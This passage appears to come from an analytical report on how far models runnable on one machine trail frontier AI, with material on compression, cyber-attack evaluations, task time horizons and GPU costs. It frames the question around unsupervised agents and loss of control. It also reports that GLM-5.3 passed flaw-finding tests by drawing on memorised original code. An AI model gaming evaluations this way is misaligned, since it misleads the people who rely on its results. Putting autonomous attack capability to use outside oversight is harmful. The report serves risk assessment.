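| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 1.8 times |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 1.6 times |
| Agents and tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 1.7 times |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 1.6 times |
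| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 1.6 times |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 1.5 times |

PrismML claims that mathematics is "nearly untouched" and that tool use stays within a few points of the original, but its own table shows tool use falling by 14 points in the 1-bit version. Mathematics looks safer partly because the original model rarely failed those tests. Failures in mathematics grew by a factor of 1.8, slightly more than in tool use. Compression seems to have multiplied the model's existing failures, much as Jang and colleagues found with Gemma, so scores fall most on tasks the original model failed more often.

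Even so, completing about two-thirds of a set of tool-use tests is a considerable achievement for a 3.9 GB model. A smaller model at 4 bits would fit in the same space and might do better, but PrismML's table doesn't include one.

### Removing experts

Users can also shrink a mixture-of-experts model by deleting some of its experts. They run sample text through the model, measure how much each expert contributes, and remove those that contribute least. This also works on models released at 4 bits. Deleting half of Kimi K3's experts would shrink it from 1,561 GB to about 840 GB. It wouldn't make the model much faster, because each token would still use 16 of the remaining experts per layer.

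Rounding changes every weight slightly, whereas deleting an expert removes whatever that expert did. If the sample text used to choose which experts to delete is all code, the smaller model may remain good at programming but become much worse at languages or law. That might suit a person with one narrow purpose, but an agent working on its own needs more of the original model's range. Keeping rarely used experts in ordinary memory is slower but safer than deleting them, since the model can still use them.

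Scores can also hide damage from removing parts of a model. Unsloth cites *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, which found that removing whole layers made many right answers wrong and many wrong ones right, with little effect on the total score. Jang and colleagues expect removal to act like quantization and amplify a model's existing mistakes, but they haven't tested this.

### How far compression can go

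A weight stored in b bits can take only 2^b values, so it can't hold more than b bits of information. The 3.9 GB Bonsai file therefore holds at most about 31 billion bits. A random ten-digit telephone number takes 33 bits, so the file could store at most about 940 million of them, however the model was trained. Models lose little ability when their weights are compressed from 16 bits to 4, which suggests that they make little use of most of the space in 16-bit weights.

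This limit applies most clearly to unrelated facts, which have no pattern that would let a model store them in less space. It sets no obvious minimum size for skills such as arithmetic, where a short procedure can cover any number of cases. Unsloth's smallest models could still answer simple factual questions but failed at using tools, so a model can stop being useful as an agent well before it runs out of room for facts.

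Compression alone cannot fit the largest models onto a 32 GB gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would take 350 GB even at one bit per parameter. Unsloth's 1-bit version is about 590 GB, 62 per cent smaller than the original. Reaching 32 GB would require halving the original size 5.6 times, and this version achieves only 1.4 of those halvings. The other 4.2 would have to come from using models with fewer parameters.

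## How far models on one machine trail the frontier

Whether smaller models can make up the difference depends on how good they are. Researchers usually measure this by how many months ago the best models performed as well as the smaller model does now.

Two lags matter here. The first is between the frontier and the best open-weight model of any size, and it determines when a capability reaches anyone who can rent a server or two. The second is between the frontier and the best model that fits on one consumer machine. This second lag matters more for whether capable AI can run outside data centres, but much less is known about it.

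### Reading a lag off the scores

In late July 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which fits on a gaming card. In a table compiled by Epoch AI, it scores 53 on the Artificial Analysis index as the index then stood. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, and o3-mini had scored 55 at the end of January 2025. The lag is six months if counted from o3-mini, the first closed model to score at least 53, and nearly eight if counted from o1, the last leading model that Qwen3 beat.

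Researchers with scores for many models can instead fit one line through the best closed models over time and another through the best open ones, then average the horizontal distance between the lines. Or they can convert a gap in points into time:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per year

All these methods are reasonable, but their estimates can differ by several months on the same data. They also measure only past gaps. Even if today's best open model matches the frontier of six months ago, open models may not match today's frontier six months from now.

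### Open-weight models of any size

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated all the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them.

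That rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a lag longer than four months, because the frontier advances 14 points a year and would take about seven months to gain 8.

Kimi K3 came out in July, after that study. Its score of 157.3 falls between those of Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6, February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7, March 2026), so it was about five months behind the frontier at release.

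The choice of test can matter more than the choice of rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were among the strongest open-weight models at release, and several groups have matched them to earlier closed models. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran their own tests. AISI reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

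| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, matched by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

The index, which relies heavily on well-known public benchmarks, gives the shortest lags. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's figure is more than three times as long as the index's.

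Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The paper describes the time as halving with each era, though 6 months is well over half of 8.5.

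*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Part of the disagreement is over R1. In the LessWrong analysis, R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, but on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score it was still 12.1 points short. Epoch AI's average estimate of the gap rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. These results don't show much of a trend to extrapolate.

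### The lag on cyber tasks

Cyber ability has had more attention than any other dangerous capability, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to prepare. AISI has 70 short tasks that each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suit a technically minded novice, and the hardest suit someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier.

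AISI's longer tests require a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Trouble sustaining long plans would matter more for loss of control, since an agent on its own needs them for almost everything.

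The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by 6 to 7 months, based on a comparison with past closed models on a version of the Capabilities Index made for cyber tasks. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 had done usually expensive security work for roughly $1,000 per result. Kimi K3's position is less clear because CAISI's preliminary estimate of its cyber ability comes from one 41-task benchmark.

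### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch AI published the only systematic study of the second lag in August 2025. It calculated that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, allowing about 6.6 GB for the KV cache and 2 GB for overhead. For the previous card, the 24 GB RTX 4090, it set the limit at 28 billion. It then collected published scores for the best open models within these limits, fitted a trend line, and measured the average distance between that line and the frontier's.

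The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning) and 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). These results are not fully independent, because the index then included the other two tests. On LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the lag was 12.4 months. The small models were gaining 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, so by the end of the period the lag was shorter than its average.

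The limit of 40 billion parameters assumes a text of only 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to about 15 GB. By the same arithmetic, the card would then hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters, unless its cache were more compact. The published scores are presumably for uncompressed models, so the study doesn't account for any ability lost in the 4-bit versions.

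Nobody seems to have repeated the study since. The table below gives a rough update by matching newer small models to the frontier models with the closest scores. The first three rows use dated scores from Epoch AI. For the last row, Tunguz reports in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI* that Qwen3.8-27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM-5.2, which yaroslavvb had already matched to GPT-5.4 on the same index.

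| Small model | Released | Score | Closest frontier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.9 (Epoch) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 (Epoch) | o1, December 2024 | 15 to 16 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 (Epoch) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 12 to 13 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 52 (Artificial Analysis) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | About 5 months |

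These lags are all imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score runs from 141.0 to 151.4. The lower end is below the score of o1, which is more than 14 months older than the Qwen model, and the upper end is above the score of GPT-5, which is less than 7 months older.

The difference between the two indexes is probably real, though. Engadget reports that in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, Qwen3.5 27B was level with GPT-5 at its medium setting on the Artificial Analysis index. The Artificial Analysis index therefore also gave a shorter lag than Epoch AI's for small models of the same generation. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's index includes private tests, which developers can't train for as easily.

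A model on one gaming card is 5 to 16 months behind the frontier on benchmarks, and about a year behind on the broader index. People with larger home machines can get closer to the frontier. GLM-5.2 runs on a workstation with a 96 GB card and a lot of ordinary memory, so the lag on such a machine is the lag for open-weight models of any size, though output is slower.

### How distillation carries ability into small models

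Small models can stay so close to the frontier partly because developers can use distillation to transfer what a large model has learned. The large model (the teacher) answers many questions, usually writing out its working. The developer discards wrong answers and trains a small model (the student) to predict the remaining text token by token. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.

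In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a distilled model of the same size and family, which it had trained on answers from R1, its large reasoning model. The distilled model scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 26 for Qwen2.5-32B. Both models needed the same hardware to hold them. The distilled model roughly matched OpenAI's o1-mini, which was then four months old.

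DeepSeek released the small model within days of R1, so distillation added almost no delay. The two lags are linked because whenever a developer publishes a stronger large model, anyone with enough computing power can use it to teach smaller ones. A developer can also distil a closed model by buying its answers, although most sellers forbid this and can close the account. Cloutier and colleagues list distillation as one reason a leading company's advances don't stay secret for long.

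A student model mostly learns what its teacher's answers cover. If it is trained only on mathematics and programming questions, it may come close to the teacher in those subjects and remain far behind in others. A small model also has less room for facts than a large one, however it is trained. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from August 2025, shows how uneven small models can be. It scored 61 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet from nine months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52 per cent, against 77 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was closer to Claude 2.1, which was then 20 months old.

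### Why the real lag is probably longer

Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test, or on the test questions themselves if they fail to filter them out. *How far behind are open models* tried to measure the effect. It divided 17 benchmarks into public ones and private ones, whose questions are kept from developers. It then recorded how long open models took to match each of a series of scores after a closed model first reached it. The gap was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

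Factors other than tuning could also explain that difference. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this could have helped closed models. All three tests that the analysis classes as reasoning are private, so the private tests also differ in subject matter. Still, CAISI's and AISI's results point the same way. So does a newer Epoch AI test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which puts open models about 7 months behind.

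Epoch AI expects tuning to be more common among small open models than large ones. A developer can also get a competitive score by focusing on fewer capabilities. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that the main GLM models can't process images and that this helps Z.ai compete on text, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve customers with far more varied needs.

Some high scores reflect memory more than skill. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, because the model could compare the altered program with the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem casts doubt on both groups' scores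 and doesn't necessarily change the lag between them. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, so its ability isn't only memory.

Comparing release dates leaves out part of the lag, because companies often finish training a model months before customers can use it. GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training finished, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a gap of about 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. Compared with the best models inside companies, open models would be several months further behind.

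People who use the models also report differences that scores don't capture. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combined score, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. One commenter on the LessWrong analysis programs with both Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, and likes the smaller model because it forces him to supervise it closely. Needing close supervision is an advantage for a programmer who wants to understand his code, but it would be a serious handicap for an unsupervised agent.

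Small models may also need more time to reach the same answer. Tunguz describes a 35-billion-parameter model on his own computer that wrote 993 tokens of reasoning before a six-word reply. Formal tests can have token budgets far beyond what one card delivers. AISI allows 100 million tokens per simulated attack, and one card would take several days to write even a tenth of that.

### How long a task open models can finish

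A *time horizon* is a better guide to what an agent could do than an exam score. The research organisation METR measures it by giving models tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take those people an hour.

METR has published few time horizons for open-weight models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* cites its November 2025 result of 58 minutes for Kimi K2. That was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimated at the time that open models trailed by an average of three months on benchmarks, so Kimi K2 was much further behind on long tasks than one would expect from benchmark scores. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model and has a wide margin of error, but it is consistent with GLM-5.2's stall on AISI's simulated network.

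In the same evaluation, Kimi K2's horizon was only 15 minutes if the model had to succeed 80 per cent of the time. An agent whose mistakes would be serious would have to keep to tasks of about that length.

Lyptus Research has measured horizons for cyber work on 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives its main results: the frontier's horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models are also about 5.7 months behind. A lag translates into task length as

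frontier horizon ÷ open model's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

On these figures, open models can finish cyber tasks about half as long as those frontier models can finish. If a model on one card were a year behind the frontier, it could finish tasks about a quarter as long as frontier models can (2^(12 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 4.3).

Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token limit increased from two million to ten million. A slow home computer generates fewer tokens before a deadline, so an agent running on it has a shorter horizon even if the model is as good.

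No published horizon seems to exist for a current model that fits on a gaming card.

### What the frontier could do 6, 12 and 18 months ago

Until someone measures the time horizon of a model that runs on one machine, the best available guide is the horizons of earlier frontier models. The horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the 12-hour figure, which was measured later. METR has since corrected some of the newer values downward by up to a fifth.

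| Lag, counting back from October 2026 | Leading model on Epoch AI's index at that date | A METR horizon from around then |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (April 2026) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| 12 months (October 2025) | GPT-5, 150.0 | 3.6 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| 18 months (April 2025) | o3, 147.3 | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) |

A few months of lag make a large difference at this pace. If a model on one card is 6 months behind the frontier, it can complete tasks that take a skilled person more than a full day about half the time. If it is 18 months behind, it can complete only one-hour tasks at that rate. The benchmark estimates centre on a lag of about a year, and the private tests and Kimi K2's horizon both suggest adding some months for long tasks. A horizon of one to four hours at 50 per cent reliability therefore seems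 most plausible for the best models that now fit on one card, and perhaps a quarter of that at 80 per cent.

An agent of that kind could do a lot of useful or harmful work in short pieces, especially with a person to check it and set the next task. It would be poorly suited to running unattended for weeks. But if the lag stays the same and horizons double even as slowly as Lyptus found for cyber work, an agent that fits on one card will handle tasks more than four times as long a year from now.

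### A measurement that would settle most of this

To measure the gap, someone would need to take the best models that fit on a 32 GB card, compress them as the card's owner would, and run them as agents on private tasks with known human completion times. Frontier models from each of the past two years should attempt the same tasks with the same tools. The small models should run on the card itself with a time limit in hours, because a token limit would not account for how slowly they generate text. The results should include time horizons at 50 per cent reliability and at 80 per cent or higher.

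Repeating this every few months would show when a home computer can run a model with a given level of ability, whether the lag on long tasks is holding steady, and whether that lag gives defenders enough time. METR's existing tasks would probably be hard enough for a first attempt, since a model this size should still fail many of them.

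## What the hardware costs to buy or rent

Gaming cards that can run AI models became much more expensive in 2026. NVIDIA's list price for the RTX 5090 is about $2,000, but in late November the cheapest one in TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) cost $6,500 after a $100 discount. Larger machines and rented data-centre GPUs also went up in price.

### What the machines cost to buy

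The server prices in this table are single quotes from China, converted at 7 yuan to the dollar. The other prices are American.

| Machine | Memory for the model | Price in late 2026 | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | $6,500 | $203 |
| AMD mini PC | 128 GB | $3,650 | $29 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | $6,995 | $55 |
| Two linked DGX Sparks | 256 GB | About $14,000 | $55 |
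| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | About $490,000 | $760 |
| Server with eight 141 GB H20s | 1,128 GB | About $460,000 | $410 |

The desktop prices come from *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026). Per dollar, the Spark provides nearly four times as much memory as the RTX 5090, but the RTX 5090 provides about seven times as much memory bandwidth. The Spark is therefore better value for a large mixture-of-experts model, and the RTX 5090 for a dense model small enough to fit on it. The table leaves out the price of the computer that the RTX 5090 needs.

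Two Sparks cost almost exactly twice as much as one. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA erhöht Preis*, NVIDIA sold a linked pair for $9,449 in February 2026, including the cable, which was about $50 more than two separate machines. A Hugging Face user proposed running Kimi K3 at home on 16 Sparks, which would cost about $112,000 at October prices, plus the network to connect them.

Published prices for servers are scarce, but SMM, a Shanghai company that tracks commodity prices, also covers computing hardware. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* includes one quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026. SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* lists a server with eight H20s on sale for 3.25 million yuan. The H20 is a chip that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with American export rules, though it kept a large memory.

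SMM cautions that single quotes don't establish a market price, and these quotes may be high by international standards. In January 2026, Knoop and Holtmann put the price of one H100 at $25,000 or more, so eight would have cost at least $200,000. The quotes are higher partly because they include the rest of the server, and probably also because of export controls. SMM also reports that whole-server prices in China had risen for three months in a row.

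Enough GPU memory for Kimi K3 would probably cost about a million dollars. Two of the H20 servers have 2,256 GB in total and would cost about $930,000. The specialist cloud Nebius charges about twice as much to rent a B300 as an H100. If a B300 also costs about twice as much to buy, a server with eight of them would cost around a million dollars. Both estimates are based on the Chinese quotes, so they could easily be too high for buyers elsewhere.

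### What the memory shortage has done

AI data centres have bought so much memory that manufacturers can't keep up. The same few companies make the memory for data-centre GPUs, graphics cards and ordinary computers, so the shortage has reached all three. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that the price of RAM had risen by 500 per cent in twelve months (*Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*).

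NVIDIA launched the DGX Spark at $3,999 in October 2025. In February 2026 it raised the price to $4,699 and blamed memory supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets 18% price increase as memory shortages bite*. By October 2026 the price was $6,995, 75 per cent more than at launch. NVIDIA also introduced a 64 GB version for $4,999, which has half the memory of the original and costs $1,000 more than the original did at launch.

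Gaming card prices have risen further and less steadily. The RTX 5090 cost about $2,250 in September 2025 and at least $5,000 a year later. In October 2026 it reached $9,400 in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). Rumours that NVIDIA was withdrawing the card from shops seem to have contributed to that peak. By mid-November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported it on sale from $6,599, with a limit of one card per customer. In Germany, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) lists cards from €7,176 on 30 November, down from a peak of more than €8,000.

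The $9,400 figure comes from a survey by the technology site TechSpot. *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) explains that the survey records the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, so the figure can change sharply when one retailer sells out. Across all models and countries, the October survey showed that prices had risen 35 per cent in three months. The November update put the rise since July at 44 per cent, according to 24.kg's *Видеокарты по всему миру подорожали на 44 процента*. The price of the RTX 5090 had fallen 4 per cent in a month, but the average card price had risen 6 per cent.

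Cheaper cards have also become more expensive, but many people can still afford them. Knoop and Holtmann priced the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti at $500 in January, and it cost $830 in late November. The 12 GB RTX 3060, the card in the workstation that ran Kimi K2.5 from second-hand Optane memory, was on sale for $414.

Growth in the data-centre business made it more expensive to run models outside data centres in 2026, because home users and data centres are now bidding for the same memory. The cheapest way to run models of a few hundred billion parameters at home is a machine with a modest graphics card and a lot of RAM, the part whose price has risen most. Still, few individuals would find $7,000 impossible to raise, and those who already owned a suitable machine before the shortage are unaffected.

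### What a GPU costs to rent

Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October 2026. The table compares its old and new rates (Asianet Newsable, 2026) with later market prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). All prices are in dollars per GPU per hour.

| GPU | Nebius before October | Nebius from 1 October | Market reading, 28 November | Rise from January to October, Ornn data |
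|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.85 | 4.50 | 2.95 | 35% |
| H200 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 6.88 | 160% |
| B200 | 7.15 | 8.50 | 9.52 | 120% |
| B300 | 7.85 | 9.50 | 10.85 | not given |

The last column uses an index from Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the figures, and Asianet Newsable reported them. The Russian site iXBT covered the same data in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) but gives rises of 54 per cent for the H100, 143 for the H200 and 111 for the B200. One of the two reports may have confused the rise since January with the gap between actual rents and those expected if GPUs lost value evenly over six years. Both give the largest rise for the H200 and a much smaller one for the H100.

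The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, 141 GB instead of 80. In late November it rented for 2.3 times as much. Renters seem to be paying mainly for memory, which makes sense because the largest open models barely fit on one server.

Rents rose unevenly. According to iXBT's article, H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter to about 23 per cent below their January level, then recovered in April and May. The H200's rent jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, then climbed again. It rose 14.7 per cent in the last week of November alone.

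Silicon Data, which also publishes rental indexes, found a smaller rise for the B200. In its figures, reported in iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), the hourly price of a B200 rose from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, and that of an H100 rose from just under $2 to nearly $3. The B200 figure is hard to reconcile with a doubling by October. The difference may come partly from the later date of Ornn's figures and partly from what each index measures.

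Gaming cards are much cheaper to rent. SMM's *Indices trade flat across the board* reports that a batch of 800 systems in China, each with eight RTX 5090s, was rented out in less than a week at 12,300 yuan a month per system. That is about $220 a month, or 31 cents an hour, for each card. At that rate, the $6,500 price of a card equals about 30 months' rent. The purchase price of the H100 server equals 40 months' rent at 85,000 yuan a month, the highest rent SMM found in the Yangtze River Delta. Anyone who wants to run a model for only a few months has a strong financial reason to rent.

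### Why one chip has several prices

In October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74, $3.53 or $4.50 an hour, depending on the measure. The $4.50 figure was Nebius's list price. The other two are mid-October figures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The $3.53 is the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. Each advertisement counts equally, even if nobody rents at that price. The $2.74 comes from an index of completed rentals at specialist clouds. Large rentals count for more in that index, and large customers can usually negotiate. The two measures also cover different providers and dates, so the gap between them isn't a reliable estimate of the discount a customer could get.

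Chips with the same name can also come with very different equipment. An H100 in a large cluster with fast links is worth more than one in an isolated server, and the PCIe version is slower. Silicon Data (2025) says it adjusts its indexes for link type, cluster size, location and performance differences between machines, but the prices customers see are unadjusted.

The price also depends on the length of the contract. A *spot* price is for capacity available immediately and changes with the market, while a contract can fix the price for years. After a year of rising rents, customers with old contracts pay less than new customers until those contracts end, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 notes in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Customers who sign for several years normally get a discount too, but for the H200 in China it had nearly disappeared by October. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices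 catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports five-year contracts at 132,000 yuan a month per server, about 1.5 per cent below the 134,000 a buyer had offered for immediate use in September.

Someone who wants to rent hardware immediately, for a short time and without a negotiated contract, will usually pay close to the advertised price. By late November, newer chips may have cost more than that. Market prices for the H200, B200 and B300 were all above Nebius's October list prices, which suggests that capacity at list price had become hard to get.

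### Why rents rose

In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's hardware could generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. If both rates held for a year, demand would roughly triple relative to supply, and sellers would have to raise prices or turn customers away.

They published this in June 2026 and said a shortage was close or had already begun. The recovery in rents that started in April and the rise in the price of older chips both fit their account. Old GPUs lose value quickly when new ones are plentiful, but even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. iXBT notes that the 32 GB V100, which is nearly ten years old, had also gone up in price because it can still run medium-sized language models.

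The estimate is rough, and Emberson and Sevilla say that supply and demand are hard to compare. Rents would also rise if limited power or construction delays held back new data centres, or if the memory shortage made new servers more expensive. Ornn's data can't separate these causes, which affect how long high rents will last. Better software can get more tokens from existing chips within months, but new memory factories take years. Rents could also fall again, as they did by almost a quarter in early 2026.

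### What a million tokens cost on a rented server

At Nebius's October prices, the cheapest hardware that can run Kimi K3 is eight B300s, which rent for $76 an hour. Sixteen H200s would cost $86 an hour, 16 B200s $136, and 32 H100s $144. Renting the eight B300s for 30 days costs about $54,700, or about $62,500 at the late-November market price.

The cost of each token depends on how many the server produces:

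cost per million tokens = rent per hour ÷ (tokens per second × 0.0036)

The table applies this to the speeds that vLLM, Lambda, NVIDIA and Hyperstack measured for Kimi K3. It uses Nebius's list prices throughout and treats the GB300 as a B300.

| Setup | Rent per hour | Total tokens a second | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s on ordinary Ethernet, one user | $144 | 5.8 | $6,900 |
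| 8 B300s, one user | $76 | 111 | $190 |
| 16 B200s, 32 requests | $136 | 298 | $127 |
| 16 B300s, one user, with speculative decoding | $152 | 370 | $114 |
| 16 B300s, 24 users | $152 | About 1,400 | $30 |

Serving 24 users on sixteen B300s costs about one-sixth as much per token as serving one user on eight. A large host serving many short requests could lower the cost further. To reach $4.20 per million tokens, eight B300s would have to generate 5,000 tokens a second in total, about seven times as many per GPU as in the 24-user setup.

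These figures count only the tokens the model writes, but most of the tokens in an agent's work are ones it reads. In NVIDIA's typical agent step, the model reads 6,400 new tokens and writes 400, with the rest of the context already in the cache. If 24 agents share the 16 GPUs and each step takes 13 seconds, which is NVIDIA's target, a step costs about 2.3 cents. If a single agent had eight B300s to itself, the writing time alone would cost 8 cents per step, and the whole step would cost up to 27 cents if it took 13 seconds.

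In January 2026, according to Knoop and Holtmann, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model. At those prices, the same step would have cost 4.2 cents, plus a charge for the cached text. Running Kimi K3 on a rented server could therefore cost less than using Opus 4.5 through an API if a group of agents kept the server busy, but it would probably cost more for a single agent with a server to itself.

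Replacing GPUs with RAM doesn't lower the cost per token much. At Nebius's October rates, enough ordinary memory to hold Kimi K3's weights costs about $6.50 an hour. Adding 128 virtual processor cores and two gaming cards at the Chinese rate brings the total to about $9 an hour, assuming a provider would rent out that combination. At the 10 to 20 tokens a second estimated earlier for such a machine, a million tokens would cost between $125 and $250. The hourly rent would be an eighth of the B300 server's, but each token would cost about the same and take several times as long.

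Hardware for small models is far cheaper to rent. A 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 should generate 35 to 75 tokens a second for one user, so at 31 cents per card-hour, a million tokens would cost between $1.10 and $2.50. That rate was for bulk rentals of whole eight-card systems, and a single card for a few days would cost more. Even at several times the price, a lone agent would pay a small fraction of what running Kimi K3 would cost.

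### When owning hardware pays for itself

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a company must use its own hardware before it becomes cheaper than buying tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. It divides the price of the GPUs by the monthly saving, which is the API bill for the same number of tokens minus the cost of electricity. It assumes prices of $2,000 for an RTX 5090 and $15,000 for an A100, electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and use during office hours only.

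The hardware's payback time depended about as much on the price of the closed model it was compared with as on the price of the hardware. For models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, it was 0.3 to 3 months. For Kimi K2, running on 16 A100s costing $240,000, it ranged from 8.7 months compared with Claude 4 Opus to 69 months compared with GPT-5.

The short break-even times for small models depend on favourable assumptions. Pan and colleagues assume that the card produces tokens at its full rate throughout working hours, about 127 million a month for LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, but they recommend these models to small companies that use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million tokens a month, the same formula gives a break-even time of 29 months against GPT-5 instead of 2.3. EXAONE also takes 32 GB at the 8 bits they assume, which would fill the card and leave no room for the KV cache. Finally, they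 count two tokens written for every one read. Agents read more than they write, and APIs charge less for reading, so the real saving per token would be smaller.

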